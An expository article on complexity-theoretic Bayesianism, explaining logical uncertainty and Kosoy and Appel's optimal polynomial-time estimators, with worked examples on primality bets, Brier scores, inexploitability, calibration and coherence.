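# Complexity-theoretic Bayesianism and optimal polynomial-time estimators

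## How can a question with a definite answer have a probability?

Complexity-theoretic Bayesianism is an attempt to extend Bayesian probability to reasoners who have limited time to compute. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a reasoner revises as evidence comes in. The standard theory covers uncertainty caused by missing information, such as uncertainty about tomorrow's weather. But it assumes that the reasoner has already worked out every consequence of the information they have, which no real reasoner has done. People are unsure of conjectures, factorisations and chess positions even when they have all the relevant facts. Complexity-theoretic Bayesianism uses tools from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Its central notion, the optimal polynomial-time estimator, is roughly the best guess that a fast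 algorithm can make.

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) introduces the problem with a bet. Two friends are out walking when a car passes with the licence plate 7614829. One of them says the number is composite and offers the other 10-to-1 odds. He has no special gift for arithmetic and has almost certainly never seen the car before, so he is guessing. Should the other friend take the bet?

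Few people can factor a seven-digit number in their heads, but some facts about it are easier to work out. By the prime number theorem, the density of primes near a large number n is about 1/ln n, or 0.063 here. 7614829 is odd, and because no even number above 2 is prime, the density among odd numbers is twice as high. Its digits add up to 37, so it is not divisible by 3, and excluding multiples of 3 raises the density by a factor of 3/2. It does not end in 0 or 5, so it is not divisible by 5 either, which raises the density by a factor of 5/4. Multiplying these together gives a probability of about 24%. (Kosoy and Appel round the density to 0.06 before multiplying and get about 22%.) At odds of 10 to 1, the bet breaks even at a probability of 1/11, or about 9%, so the friend accepts. He loses, because 7614829 is the product of 271 and 28099.

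It was still a good bet, because at 22% the expected profit is about 1.4 times the stake. Someone who stopped at the raw density of 6% would have been right to refuse. Only the arithmetic changed the decision, since nobody learned anything new about the car. If the friend had gone on dividing by 7, 11, 13 and so on, the same rule would have raised his estimate with every prime that failed to divide the number, to a little over 60% after 269. The next prime, 271, does divide the number, so the estimate would then have dropped to zero.

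The 24% can't be a long-run frequency, which is what a frequentist means by probability, because the number is either prime or not. Kosoy and Appel point out that a classical Bayesian would have to assign a probability of 0 or 1, because the digits already contain all the information needed to settle the question. They conclude that some uncertainty is complexity-theoretic, meaning that it comes from a shortage of computation.

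Kosoy and Appel have in mind questions that can be settled in an amount of time known beforehand, such as whether 7614829 is prime. "There are no odd perfect numbers" is different (a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does). A counterexample might take arbitrarily long to find, and if there is none, no finite search will show that. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is even further removed, since the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Kosoy and Appel think it much less clear that such statements have meaningful probabilities at all.

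### Logical omniscience

The difficulty comes from a standard rule of probability. *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (Good, 1950) states that if H implies E, then the probability of E given H is 1, setting aside the case where H is itself almost impossible. The rule applies whether or not anyone has noticed the implication. A reasoner who obeys it is therefore certain of every consequence of what he believes, including every theorem of arithmetic. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Alan Turing criticized the same assumption in a passage that *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses as an epigraph. He calls it a fallacy, to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, to assume that a mind presented with a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

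The British statistician I. J. Good liked to illustrate the problem with chess. The rules and the position on the board determine the result of perfect play, yet a player's confidence in a win rises and falls as he thinks. Good later called probabilities that change through thought alone "dynamic". His version of the rule about implications applies only once the reasoner has seen the implication.

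The philosopher Ian Hacking looked further into what justifies the axioms in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012), an essay from 1967. It starts from a case described by the statistician L. J. Savage, in which someone has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, that person must compute the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. To avoid this, Hacking proposed requiring certainty only about the logical truths that the person knows to be true.

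He supported this with a new reading of the Dutch book argument, the standard defence of the axioms. The argument is that anyone who breaks the axioms will accept a set of bets that loses money in every possible case. Suppose the friend pays 24 pence for a ticket worth a pound if 7614829 is prime. The ticket cannot pay out, so if "possible" means logically possible, he has accepted a sure loss and his 24% was irrational. Hacking counted as possible whatever the person has not yet ruled out, which makes the ticket an ordinary gamble. In a 2004 paper, the logician Haim Gaifman similarly imposed the axioms only within a limited set of sentences, relative to the logical connections that a reasoner of limited deductive power has established.

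These proposals permit a reasoner to be unsure of a theorem but give much less guidance on how unsure he should be. Someone who has noticed nothing about 7614829 could give it a 90% chance of being prime without breaking any of Hacking's rules. Yet 24% is plainly a better estimate, and the natural explanation is that about 24% of nearby numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 are prime. This is a reason to judge estimates by their accuracy over a whole population of questions, as Kosoy and Appel do. They object that earlier constructions of probabilities for logical sentences either need enormous computations (some need an oracle for the halting problem, which no computer can solve) or have much weaker properties to recommend them as probabilities.

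### What coherence costs

A limited reasoner may be unable even to keep his probabilities consistent with one another. Suppose he gives A probability 0.6, B probability 0.6, and "A and B" probability 0.1. Then "A or B" must have probability 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, which is impossible. This mistake is easy to catch, but catching every mistake of this kind is much harder.

A set of probabilities is coherent if some distribution over the possible cases reproduces it. Two sentences can have four cases: both true, both false, only the first true, and only the second true. Checking coherence means looking for non-negative weights on these cases that add up to 1 and give each sentence its stated probability. With n independent sentences, the number of cases can reach 2^n. For 300 sentences that is about 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

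There is strong reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the long list in general. Assigning probability 1 to a single formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is coherent exactly when some combination of truth values makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, SAT, so a fast test for coherence would also be a fast way to solve SAT. SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, however long they take to find. It is also NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for SAT would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

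The coherence problem is also in NP. Probabilities for m formulas give m + 1 linear equations, one for each formula and one requiring the weights to sum to 1. If these equations have a solution in non-negative weights, they have one with at most m + 1 nonzero weights. A short list of cases with their weights therefore proves that a coherent assignment is coherent. So the problem, known as probabilistic satisfiability, is NP-complete, as Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou showed in 1988.

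This is a statement about the worst case, and many real collections of beliefs will be easy to check. Coherence alone is trivial to achieve. A reasoner can declare every basic sentence false, work out the truth value of each compound sentence from that, and assign probabilities of 0 or 1 to match, but those probabilities are useless. The difficulty arises when coherent probabilities have to fit judgments that the reasoner already holds. Theories for bounded reasoners therefore weaken the requirement. The laws of probability hold up to a small average error for optimal polynomial-time estimators, and in the limit of long deliberation for logical induction, a scheme that sets prices on mathematical sentences as a market would.

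### Which algorithms count as fast

Complexity theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n^2 or n^5. The size of a number is its count of digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates the difference between efficient and inefficient algorithms with two old procedures. Euclid's algorithm, which tests whether two numbers have a common factor, needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit. Trial division, which looks for a factor by trying every candidate, needs divisions in proportion to the number itself, so each additional digit multiplies the work by ten.

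Aaronson gives several reasons for drawing the line at polynomials. Whether a problem falls on the polynomial or the exponential side almost never depends on details such as how the input is encoded or how many tapes the Turing machine has. A polynomial-time algorithm that calls another as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time. And in practice, "polynomial" and "exponential" have matched "usable" and "unusable" often enough that computer scientists have become comfortable equating them.

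Aaronson himself raises an objection to the distinction between polynomial and exponential time. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps is exponential and one that takes n^10000 steps is polynomial, yet anyone would prefer the exponential one. (It takes fewer steps until the input is about 31 trillion symbols long.) Some growth rates, such as n^(log n), are neither polynomial nor exponential. The choice of machine can also matter, since a quantum computer can solve some problems in polynomial time that have no known polynomial-time algorithm on an ordinary computer. Aaronson sees it as a merit that the distinction reflects a difference that large.

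For bounded probability, the argument from subroutines is the most important. A typical proof assumes that some estimator is the best, then derives a contradiction by building a slightly better one that runs it as a subroutine. With a limit of exactly n^2 steps, the second estimator might exceed the limit and the proof would fail. The objection from absurd exponents still applies, as does the related objection that a guarantee about behaviour as n grows does not cover any particular n.

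By this standard the licence plate is not a very good example. In 2004 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a polynomial-time test for primality, so the friend's uncertainty came from his weak mental arithmetic, and a computer should assign 7614829 a probability of 0. Uncertainty that no polynomial-time reasoner can remove needs harder problems, and whether such problems exist in the relevant classes is an open question. P is the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve, and nobody has proved that it differs from NP. Brute force can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by checking about 2^n strings. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson recounts, Kurt Gödel wrote that if a method took only about n or n^2 steps, machines could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. A bounded reasoner with such a method would come close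 to logical omniscience about everything with a reasonably short proof. Most complexity theorists assume that no such method exists.

### Hard on average

A program that prints "composite" and stops answers the question about 7614829 correctly, so only an infinite family of questions can be hard for algorithms in general. In average-case complexity, one specifies a probability distribution over inputs for each value of a size parameter k, such as the uniform distribution over k-digit numbers, and studies how well an algorithm does on a random input as k grows. These distributions also give an exact definition of the population of questions from the licence-plate example. Kosoy and Appel stress that the quality of an estimate depends on the distribution as well as on the question.

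One established standard of success in this setting is to answer correctly except with negligible probability. A quantity is negligible if it eventually falls below every inverse power of k, such as 1/k or 1/k^2. For example, 2^(−k) is negligible, but 1/k^100 is not. This definition suits polynomial time because an algorithm that repeats a step polynomially many times, each with a negligible chance of failure, still has a negligible chance of failing overall. Kosoy and Appel loosen the correctness requirement by letting an algorithm's error stay large, provided that no other polynomial-time algorithm's error is smaller by more than a negligible amount.

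Kosoy and Appel sometimes also allow the algorithm advice, a short string that depends on k and is the same for all inputs of that size. The algorithm is given this string, however hard it was to find. Even one bit of advice per size is surprisingly powerful, because the bit for k could record whether the k-th computer program ever halts, which no algorithm can determine in general. Kosoy and Appel concede that algorithms with advice are not entirely realistic. They suggest thinking of advice as the result of slow preparation done beforehand, which lets the algorithm answer each question quickly, but they note that this reading works only when the advice is computable. An algorithm that uses no advice is called uniform.

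The clearest examples of lasting computational uncertainty come from one-way functions. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute, but any efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces f(x). The familiar candidate is multiplying two large random primes. Multiplication is fast, whereas the best known factoring method takes, by Aaronson's figures, roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps for an n-digit number. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof would imply that P differs from NP, but P might differ from NP even if one-way functions don't exist.

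If one-way functions exist, some of them have a hard-core predicate, which is a yes-or-no property of x that is easy to compute from x but that no efficient algorithm can guess from f(x) with a success rate noticeably above one half. If f also never maps two inputs to the same output, then f(x) determines x and therefore the answer. A Bayesian with unlimited time would assign a probability of 0 or 1, but no efficient algorithm can do more than negligibly better than assigning 1/2 every time. In this case, a question with a definite answer has a probability that further polynomial-time computation will not improve.

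### Scores and regret

Comparing estimators requires a way to score them. The Brier score of a forecast p is its squared distance from the outcome: (1 − p)^2 if the event happens and p^2 if it does not, with lower scores better. Suppose the event has true probability q. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)^2 + (1 − q)p^2 = (p − q)^2 + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so the forecaster does best by choosing p = q. A score is called proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not proper. Its expected value is linear in p, so the forecaster does best by rounding every belief below one half down to 0 and every belief above it up to 1. On numbers like the licence plate, a forecast of 24% has an average Brier score of about 0.18, which is better than the 0.24 for always answering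 "composite", even though the number on the plate was composite.

The same calculation works for quantities other than yes-or-no events, because the forecast with the least expected squared error is always the mean. The mean also minimizes the expected value of every other score in a family called Bregman losses, so Kosoy and Appel go too far when they call the Brier score the only rule that is proper for expected values in general. Squared error is the only Bregman loss that depends just on the difference between forecast and outcome.

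Suppose someone draws a number x at random and reveals only a summary of it, such as its rough size and whether 2, 3 or 5 divides it. The conditional probability that x is prime, given the summary, is the forecast with the least squared error among all forecasts that depend only on the summary. Kosoy and Appel start from this property, which can be stated without conditional probability. Replacing "depend only on the summary" with "run in polynomial time" gives a notion of probability for a reasoner who sees all of x but has limited time to think about it.

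Learning from a stream of data calls for a different standard, usually a Bayesian mixture. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each assigning probabilities to possible data, and gives hypothesis i a prior weight w_i. Its prediction is the weighted average of theirs, and Bayes' rule shifts the weights towards the hypotheses that predict well. Since the average includes w_i times the probability that hypothesis i gave to the data, it is at least that large. If loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most log2(1/w_i) bits, however long the data run and whatever produced them. The learner's regret is its excess loss over the best option in the comparison class.

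Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s to let the list contain every computer program, with weight 2^(−L) for a program L bits long. With this prior, if a 1,000-bit program predicts the data well, the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits more than that program over the whole future. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable because some programs never halt and no general method can identify them, so nothing that runs on a computer can match this guarantee exactly. One can instead limit the list to programs of at most L bits and stop each after T steps. Computing the mixture directly then takes on the order of 2^L × T steps, which is polynomial in the size parameter only if T is polynomial and L grows at most logarithmically.

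## What is an optimal polynomial-time estimator?

Kosoy and Appel build up to their definition from a small finite model. In it, x has a known distribution D on a finite set, and an estimator must estimate f(x) from only a summary of x, called m(x). In this model, every function of m(x) counts as "efficient". The estimator with the least mean squared error is the conditional mean, which is the average of f over all the x that share the same summary.

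Take x uniform on the numbers 1 to 8, let f(x) be 1 if x is prime and 0 otherwise, and let m(x) be the parity of x. Three of the four odd numbers are prime (3, 5 and 7), and so is one of the four even numbers (2). The best estimator of f(x) given m(x) answers 3/4 for odd numbers and 1/4 for even ones. On the odd numbers, its squared error is 1/16 three times and 9/16 once, an average of 3/16, or 0.1875. The even numbers give the same average. The constant answer 1/2, which is the best possible without knowing the parity, has an error of 0.25. The rule "odd means prime" also has an error of 0.25, because it is wrong on two of the eight numbers, 1 and 2.

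If x is instead uniform on 1 to 16, only five of the eight odd numbers are prime, so the best answer for an odd number drops from 3/4 to 5/8. The full theory depends on the distribution in the same way. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, describes an optimal estimator as assigning probabilities to an entire family of questions at once, never to an isolated question.

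### Replacing the summary with a time limit

In the real definition, the questions come as a distributional estimation problem, which is a pair (D, f). D is now a family of distributions over binary strings, one for each value of the size parameter k and written D^k, and f is a bounded real-valued function on those strings. When f takes only the values 0 and 1, an estimate works as a probability. For other functions it works as an expected value. (The general theory allows several size parameters, so that one can measure the size of the question and another the computing time available.)

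An estimator is an algorithm that takes k, x, some random bits and an advice string for size k, and always halts in time polynomial in k. Kosoy and Appel allow the amounts of randomness and advice to each be zero, bounded by a constant, logarithmic in k or polynomial in k. MIRI likens algorithms with advice to programs with infinitely long source code, although the algorithm uses only a finite part of that code at each size.

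If the number of random coin flips could be any function of k, the number itself would amount to extra advice, so the definition requires that the algorithm can compute this number efficiently from k and the advice it is given. Once the advice is long enough, flipping coins doesn't help, because for each k some particular sequence of flips does at least as well as the average, and the advice can include that sequence.

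Allowing more advice makes more algorithms candidates for optimality, but each candidate must then do well against a larger set of competing algorithms.

The definition also requires a choice of which errors count as asymptotically small. These errors form a set F of bounded non-negative functions of k, called the fall space. If two functions are in F, then so is their sum, which lets a proof combine several comparisons that each have a small error. Any non-negative function that lies below a member of F is also in F. Finally, F must contain 2^(−h(k)) for some polynomial h, to allow for rounding errors such as those that arise when an algorithm approximates a probability of 1/3 with coin flips. The negligible functions form a fall space, and so do the non-negative functions bounded by a constant multiple of 1/k.

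With those choices made, an efficient algorithm P with bounded output is an optimal polynomial-time estimator for (D, f) if, for every efficient algorithm Q, there is an ε in F such that for every k

E[(P − f)^2] ≤ E[(Q − f)^2] + ε(k).

The averages are over x drawn from D^k and over any coin flips.

This requirement is hard to meet because P's running time has a fixed exponent, such as 5 in k^5, but P must do about as well as estimators that take k^6 or k^60 steps. Some problems have no optimal estimator, and whether one exists can depend on how much advice is allowed.

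The condition is less strict about certainty. P can output 1 without having found a proof. Under squared error, the penalty for a confident but false answer is only 1, so P can make such mistakes on a negligible fraction of questions and remain optimal. Kosoy and Appel considered a logarithmic score, which gives false certainty an infinite penalty, but found that it creates other difficulties and set it aside. P can also give answers below 0 or above 1, but these can be moved to the nearest end of the interval without increasing the error.

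### Why optimality is only asymptotic

Without ε, P would have to do at least as well as every rival at every size, and only an estimator that never errs could do that. Suppose P has some error at k = 50, where the questions are 50-bit strings. A rival can beat P at that size by storing a table of the correct answers, and copy P at all other sizes. The table has 2^50 entries, about 10^15, but that number doesn't grow with k, so the rival still runs in polynomial time. The same method works for any finite set of sizes.

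Because the definition allows ε, an estimator's behaviour at any finite set of sizes doesn't affect whether it is optimal. For example, if P is optimal, so is a version of P that answers 0 to every question up to k = 1,000,000.

How fast ε must shrink can affect whether a problem has an optimal estimator. Kosoy developed earlier versions of the theory in 2015 forum posts, calling the estimators "optimal predictors". These were Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which amount to polynomial-time algorithms with polynomial advice. *Quasi-optimal predictors* relaxed the requirement from a negligible ε to one that merely tends to zero, and gave a problem that has a predictor of the relaxed kind but no optimal predictor. *Optimal predictor schemes* then treated both kinds as cases of a single definition with an adjustable "error space", the forerunner of the fall space. Kosoy posted the full paper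 in 2016, Appel joined as co-author for the 2019 revision, and the 115-page journal version appeared in 2020.

An optimal estimator may fall far short of solving a problem on most inputs, which is the more usual goal in average-case complexity. The class HeurP formalizes that goal. It contains the yes-or-no problems, each paired with its distributions, for which an algorithm can push the fraction of wrong answers below any chosen δ in time polynomial in k and 1/δ.

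The two goals coincide when the best achievable error shrinks to zero. Kosoy and Appel call an estimator perfect if its mean squared error lies in F. Rounding a perfect estimator's outputs to 0 or 1 gives correct answers on most inputs. A rounded answer is wrong only if the estimate was at least 1/2 away from the truth, which makes its squared error at least 1/4. The fraction of wrong answers is therefore at most four times the mean squared error. With a mean squared error of 0.001, at most 0.4% of the rounded answers are wrong. With a mean squared error of 0.25, the bound is 100% and therefore uninformative, but an estimator with that error can still be optimal.

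The paper's subtitle describes optimal polynomial-time estimators as "a Bayesian notion of approximation algorithm" in this sense. Computer scientists normally use "approximation algorithm" for optimisation problems, where an answer can be slightly worse than the best one, such as a delivery route 5% longer than the shortest. A yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong, so an estimator gives a probability instead, and squared error measures how far that probability is from the truth. Levin's universal search is optimal in a different sense, because it finds correct solutions to NP problems in the least possible time, up to a polynomial, whereas an optimal estimator minimises error within a time limit set in advance.

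### Errors that no efficient gambler can exploit

The same paper has a second definition, which looks at the estimator's errors directly instead of comparing it with rivals. Suppose that S is an efficient algorithm with bounded output, which receives x and P's answer to x and may flip coins of its own. Kosoy and Appel require that, for every such S, the size of

E[(P − f)·S]

is at most some ε(k) in F. The factor P − f is positive when P overestimates and negative when it underestimates. The requirement is that no efficient algorithm can produce numbers that correlate with this signed error. They describe a P that satisfies it as inexploitable.

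The condition comes from geometry. A function on the numbers 1 to 8 is a list of eight values, so it is a point in eight-dimensional space. If the average product E[fg] is the inner product of two such points, mean squared error is squared distance. The functions that depend only on parity form a plane in this space. The best of them, P, is the point of the plane nearest to f, so the line from P to f is perpendicular to the plane. We can check this from the errors P − f, which are 3/4, −1/4, −1/4 and −1/4 for the odd numbers and −3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4 for the even numbers. Each group adds up to zero. A function S that depends only on parity multiplies each group by a constant, so E[(P − f)·S] is exactly zero.

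In the full theory, the set of efficient algorithms replaces the plane. The analogy is loose, because a randomised algorithm is neither a function nor a point in a plane, but the reasoning about right angles still holds up to small errors.

The condition also describes a betting game. A gambler with a polynomial-time computer sees each question and P's estimate, then chooses a stake S, which is positive if she thinks the estimate is too high and negative if she thinks it is too low. She collects (P − f)·S. P is inexploitable if none of her strategies makes more than an asymptotically small profit on average. This resembles a Dutch book argument, except that the gambler has limited computing power and doesn't pick the questions. A gambler who knows that 7614829 is composite will win whenever that number comes up, but there are nine million seven-digit numbers, so the knowledge is worth almost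 nothing on average. To beat P, she needs a rule that works on a noticeable share of the questions, at infinitely many sizes.

Letting her see P's answer matters only if P flips coins. Otherwise she could run P herself.

### How the two definitions fit together

Every inexploitable estimator is optimal. To see why, take any rival Q, write Q − f as (Q − P) + (P − f), and square:

E[(Q − f)^2] = E[(P − f)^2] + E[(Q − P)^2] + 2E[(Q − P)(P − f)].

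The gambler can compute both estimates, so she could stake Q − P, and the last term is therefore asymptotically small. The term before it is never negative, so Q's error can't be lower than P's by more than a small amount. In the parity example, with Q the constant 1/2, the last term is exactly zero and the equation becomes 0.25 = 0.1875 + 0.0625, an instance of Pythagoras' theorem.

The equation also shows that the answers are essentially unique. If Q is optimal too, its error is almost the same as P's, so E[(Q − P)^2] must be small. Two inexploitable estimators for the same problem can therefore disagree noticeably on only a small share of the questions, which gives some justification for speaking of *the* probability that a polynomial-time reasoner should assign.

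Conversely, a successful gambling strategy can be used to improve P. Suppose that P is the constant 1/2 and the gambler stakes S = 1 on odd numbers and S = −1 on even ones. Then E[(P − f)·S] = −1/4, so she would profit by reversing every stake. We can correct the estimator by subtracting a multiple of S, so that Q = P − tS. With t = −1/4, Q is 3/4 on odd numbers and 1/4 on even ones, which is the best estimator based on parity.

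In general the correction lowers the squared error by

2t·E[(P − f)·S] − t^2·E[S^2].

Let c = |E[(P − f)·S]|, with S scaled so that |S| ≤ 1. Setting t to c or −c, whichever has the right sign, lowers the error by at least c^2. If P is optimal, no rival improves on it by more than ε, so c^2 ≤ ε and c ≤ √ε. An optimal estimator is therefore inexploitable, but with a larger tolerance. For example, if an estimator's squared error is within 0.0001 of the best possible, the gambler could still make an average profit of up to 0.01. With a fall space built on 1/k, the gambler's profit only has to shrink like 1/√k.

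Kosoy and Appel need a short advice string for this argument. The sign and size of the right t can change with k in a way that no algorithm can predict, so the corrected estimator has to read t from the advice. If t is rounded to a power of two, the advice only has to record its sign and exponent, and a string of length logarithmic in k is always enough.

Neither complication arises when the errors are negligible. The square root of a negligible function is also negligible, and advice is unnecessary. If c is at least 1/k^d for infinitely many k, then E[(P − f)·S] has the same sign for infinitely many of those k. A rival that always uses that sign, with t of size 1/k^d, improves on P by at least 1/k^(2d) for each of these k. This improvement isn't negligible, so P wasn't optimal.

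The betting version is usually easier to work with, because the error appears only to the first power. For example, if P1 and P2 are inexploitable for f1 and f2, then P1 + P2 is inexploitable for f1 + f2, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Much of the parallel with ordinary probability theory depends on calculations like this.

### A bit that stays at one half

The theory would not be very interesting if optimal estimators existed only for problems that efficient algorithms can already solve. A reader raised a similar worry about an early forum draft of the theory, *A complexity theoretic approach to logical uncertainty draft*. He asked whether the class of problems with optimal predictors contained anything non-trivial, such as a problem akin to calculating digits of π.

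An example from cryptography rests on the unproved assumption that there is a one-way function g that never sends two inputs to the same output. Someone picks two random k-bit strings, x and y, and publishes g(x) and y. The question is whether the number of places where x and y both have a 1 is odd. For x = 1011 and y = 0110, the only such place is the third, so the answer is yes. Together, g(x) and y determine the answer, but Goldreich and Levin proved that this bit is a hard-core predicate, so no efficient algorithm can guess it noticeably better than a coin flip.

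Kosoy and Appel prove that the constant 1/2 is an optimal estimator here, with negligible errors and no advice. Its squared error is always exactly 1/4. Suppose that some efficient Q had a mean squared error of at most 1/4 − 1/k^d for infinitely many k. One could turn Q into a method of guessing the bit: compute Q's estimate α, then guess "yes" with probability α. If the true bit is b, this guess is wrong with probability |α − b|. The mean of |α − b| is at most the square root of the mean of its square, so the overall chance of a wrong guess is at most

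√(1/4 − 1/k^d) ≤ 1/2 − 1/k^d.

The guesser would then be right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/k^d at infinitely many sizes, which contradicts Goldreich and Levin's theorem. For example, an estimator with a squared error of 0.24 would give a guesser that is right at least 51% of the time.

If g is hard to invert even with polynomial advice, the constant 1/2 is also optimal among estimators that have such advice. This covers the circuits of the early drafts, so it answers the reader's question, but only conditionally. The answer is perhaps not very satisfying either, because the problem is hard but its optimal estimator gives every question the same answer. The estimator becomes more varied if a coin flip decides, for each question, whether to publish the hidden bit too. An optimal estimator then repeats the bit when it is published and answers 1/2 when it isn't, for a mean squared error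 of 1/8. To do noticeably better, an estimator would need an error noticeably below 1/4 on the questions where the bit is missing, which the argument above rules out.

The example is also a standard way of making pseudorandom bits, which come from a deterministic process but look random to any efficient observer. If g maps k-bit strings to k-bit strings, then g(x), y and the hidden bit together form a string of 2k + 1 bits. The string is made from only 2k random bits, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from 2k + 1 coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Kosoy and Appel call pseudorandomness and optimal estimation complementary. Research on pseudorandomness constructs deterministic processes that look random to bounded observers, while an optimal estimator takes a deterministic process and computes averages over the random distribution it appears to follow to such observers.

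Inexploitability makes this exact for yes-or-no questions, including those where the best estimate varies from one question to the next. Let P be an inexploitable estimator with answers between 0 and 1. Replace each true answer f(x) with the flip of a coin that lands on 1 with probability P(x), and suppose that an efficient test T tries to detect the replacement. T receives x, P(x) and a bit b, which is either the true answer or the coin flip, and outputs 0 or 1. The difference between its average output on true answers and on coin flips is

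E[(f − P)·(T(x, P(x), 1) − T(x, P(x), 0))].

The gambler could compute the second factor and use it as her stake, so the whole expression is asymptotically small. No efficient test can distinguish the true answers from flips of coins with the biases that P assigns.

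## Which laws of probability do these estimators obey?

If no efficient test can distinguish the true answers from coin flips with the biases that P assigns, P's estimates should satisfy any law of probability that an efficient test could check. Kosoy and Appel prove several of these laws separately. Each law holds approximately, with a small average error that is larger for rare kinds of question, and some of the proofs also need advice.

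### Calibration

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 60 people a probability between 70% and 80% of being married. If she is well calibrated, roughly 42 to 48 of them should be married. For an optimal estimator, let α be the share of questions whose estimates fall between a and b. Kosoy and Appel prove that the fraction of these questions with the answer "yes" lies between a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α), for some ε in the fall space.

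To see why, suppose P's estimates in the band are too high by d on average. A rival estimator can copy P outside the band and subtract d inside it. This lowers the mean squared error inside the band by d^2, and the overall error by αd^2. Since P is optimal, αd^2 can't exceed ε, so d is at most √(ε/α). With ε = 0.0001, the deviation is at most 0.01 if every question falls in the band and at most 0.1 if 1% of them do. If only one question in 10,000 does, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out because probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

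The rival uses d, which can change unpredictably with k, so it reads d from its advice. The theorem therefore assumes that the advice is long enough to record a number to within an error in the fall space. If the fall space consists of functions bounded by a multiple of 1/k, about log2(k) bits are enough.

The betting definition gives a version of calibration that needs no advice. A gambler who stakes 1 on every question in the band and 0 elsewhere wins αd on average, so if P is inexploitable with tolerance ε, then d is at most ε/α. This bound is often worse than the one from the direct argument. For example, an excess squared error of 0.0001 allows a betting tolerance of 0.01. For a band with 1% of the questions, the betting bound is then 0.01/0.01 = 1, while the direct argument gives 0.1. When the errors are negligible, the difference doesn't matter, and calibration holds without advice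 for every band whose share of the questions is at least 1/k^c for some fixed c.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Exactly half of the numbers from 1 to 8 are prime, so someone who always answers 1/2 is perfectly calibrated, although the best estimator based on parity has a lower squared error. But Kosoy and Appel's theorem also applies when any efficiently recognisable set of questions replaces the band, so P's average estimate on each such set must match the true frequency to within the same bound. The constant 1/2 fails this test on the odd numbers, three quarters of which are prime.

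### Changing the mix of questions

In ordinary probability, making high barometer readings more common doesn't change the chance of rain given a reading, as long as the weather behind each reading stays the same. The bounded version replaces the reading with whatever an efficient algorithm can work out from x. Suppose an efficient algorithm W gives each question a non-negative, bounded weight, and questions now appear in proportion to their old probability times their weight. With enough advice, an optimal P remains optimal for the new distribution. If the largest weight is 1, the allowed error increases from ε to roughly ε divided by the average weight. For example, if W keeps 1% of the questions and discards the rest, the allowed error is about 100 times larger.

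The proof compares P with estimators that combine P with another estimator Q. For each threshold t, the combined estimator uses Q on questions with weight at least t and P on the others. None of these combined estimators improves on P by more than ε. As t ranges from 0 to the largest weight, the fraction of thresholds at which the combined estimator uses Q on a given question is proportional to that question's weight. Averaging the comparison over these thresholds therefore gives the weighted comparison between P and Q. The advice is needed to record the threshold.

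Kosoy and Appel describe W as an adversary, but a limited one. If the number 1 became twice as common as each of 3, 5 and 7, the best answer for odd numbers would fall from 3/4 to 3/5. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because in the parity model an efficient weight can depend only on parity. Similarly, the 24% estimate for the licence plate is safe against a friend who picks plates by a polynomial-time rule that the estimator's rivals could also use, but not against one with much more computing power who factors the numbers beforehand and offers bets only on composite ones.

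### Sums and coherence

Expected values are linear: E[t1·F1 + t2·F2] = t1·E[F1] + t2·E[F2]. The rule already given for sums of inexploitable estimators also holds when the estimators are multiplied by fixed rational numbers t1 and t2. If P1 and P2 estimate F1 and F2 with tolerances ε1 and ε2, then t1·P1 + t2·P2 estimates t1·F1 + t2·F2 with a tolerance of at most |t1|·ε1 + |t2|·ε2. The proof uses no advice.

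Starting from squared error is less convenient because the squared error of P1 + P2 contains the average of (P1 − f1)(P2 − f2), and knowing that P1 and P2 are each optimal doesn't obviously control this term. The usual approach is to first convert an optimal estimator into an inexploitable one, which can replace the error bound with its square root and require some additional advice.

Linearity gives an approximate form of coherence. The earlier estimates of 0.6 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.1 for "A and B" imply an estimate of 1.1 for "A or B". A gambler who sees them can bet that this value is too high and win at least 0.1 each time, since the true value of "A or B" is at most 1. If the three tolerances add up to 0.001, such estimates can occur on at most 1% of the questions.

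This is compatible with the NP-completeness of checking coherence, because the gambler has to find an inconsistency before she can bet on it. The estimator can therefore be inexploitable even if its estimates for many sentences are incoherent in a way that no efficient algorithm can detect.

### Conditional probability

Textbooks usually define Pr[A | B] as Pr[A and B] / Pr[B]. Kosoy and Appel instead define the conditional estimate separately, so the formula becomes a theorem they have to prove. A conditional estimator for f given L is an optimal estimator for f when x is drawn from D restricted to the set L, which amounts to a promise that x belongs to L. The estimator already has all of x, so a reasoner with unlimited time could have checked the promise. For example, the promise might be that 7614829 has no prime factor below 100.

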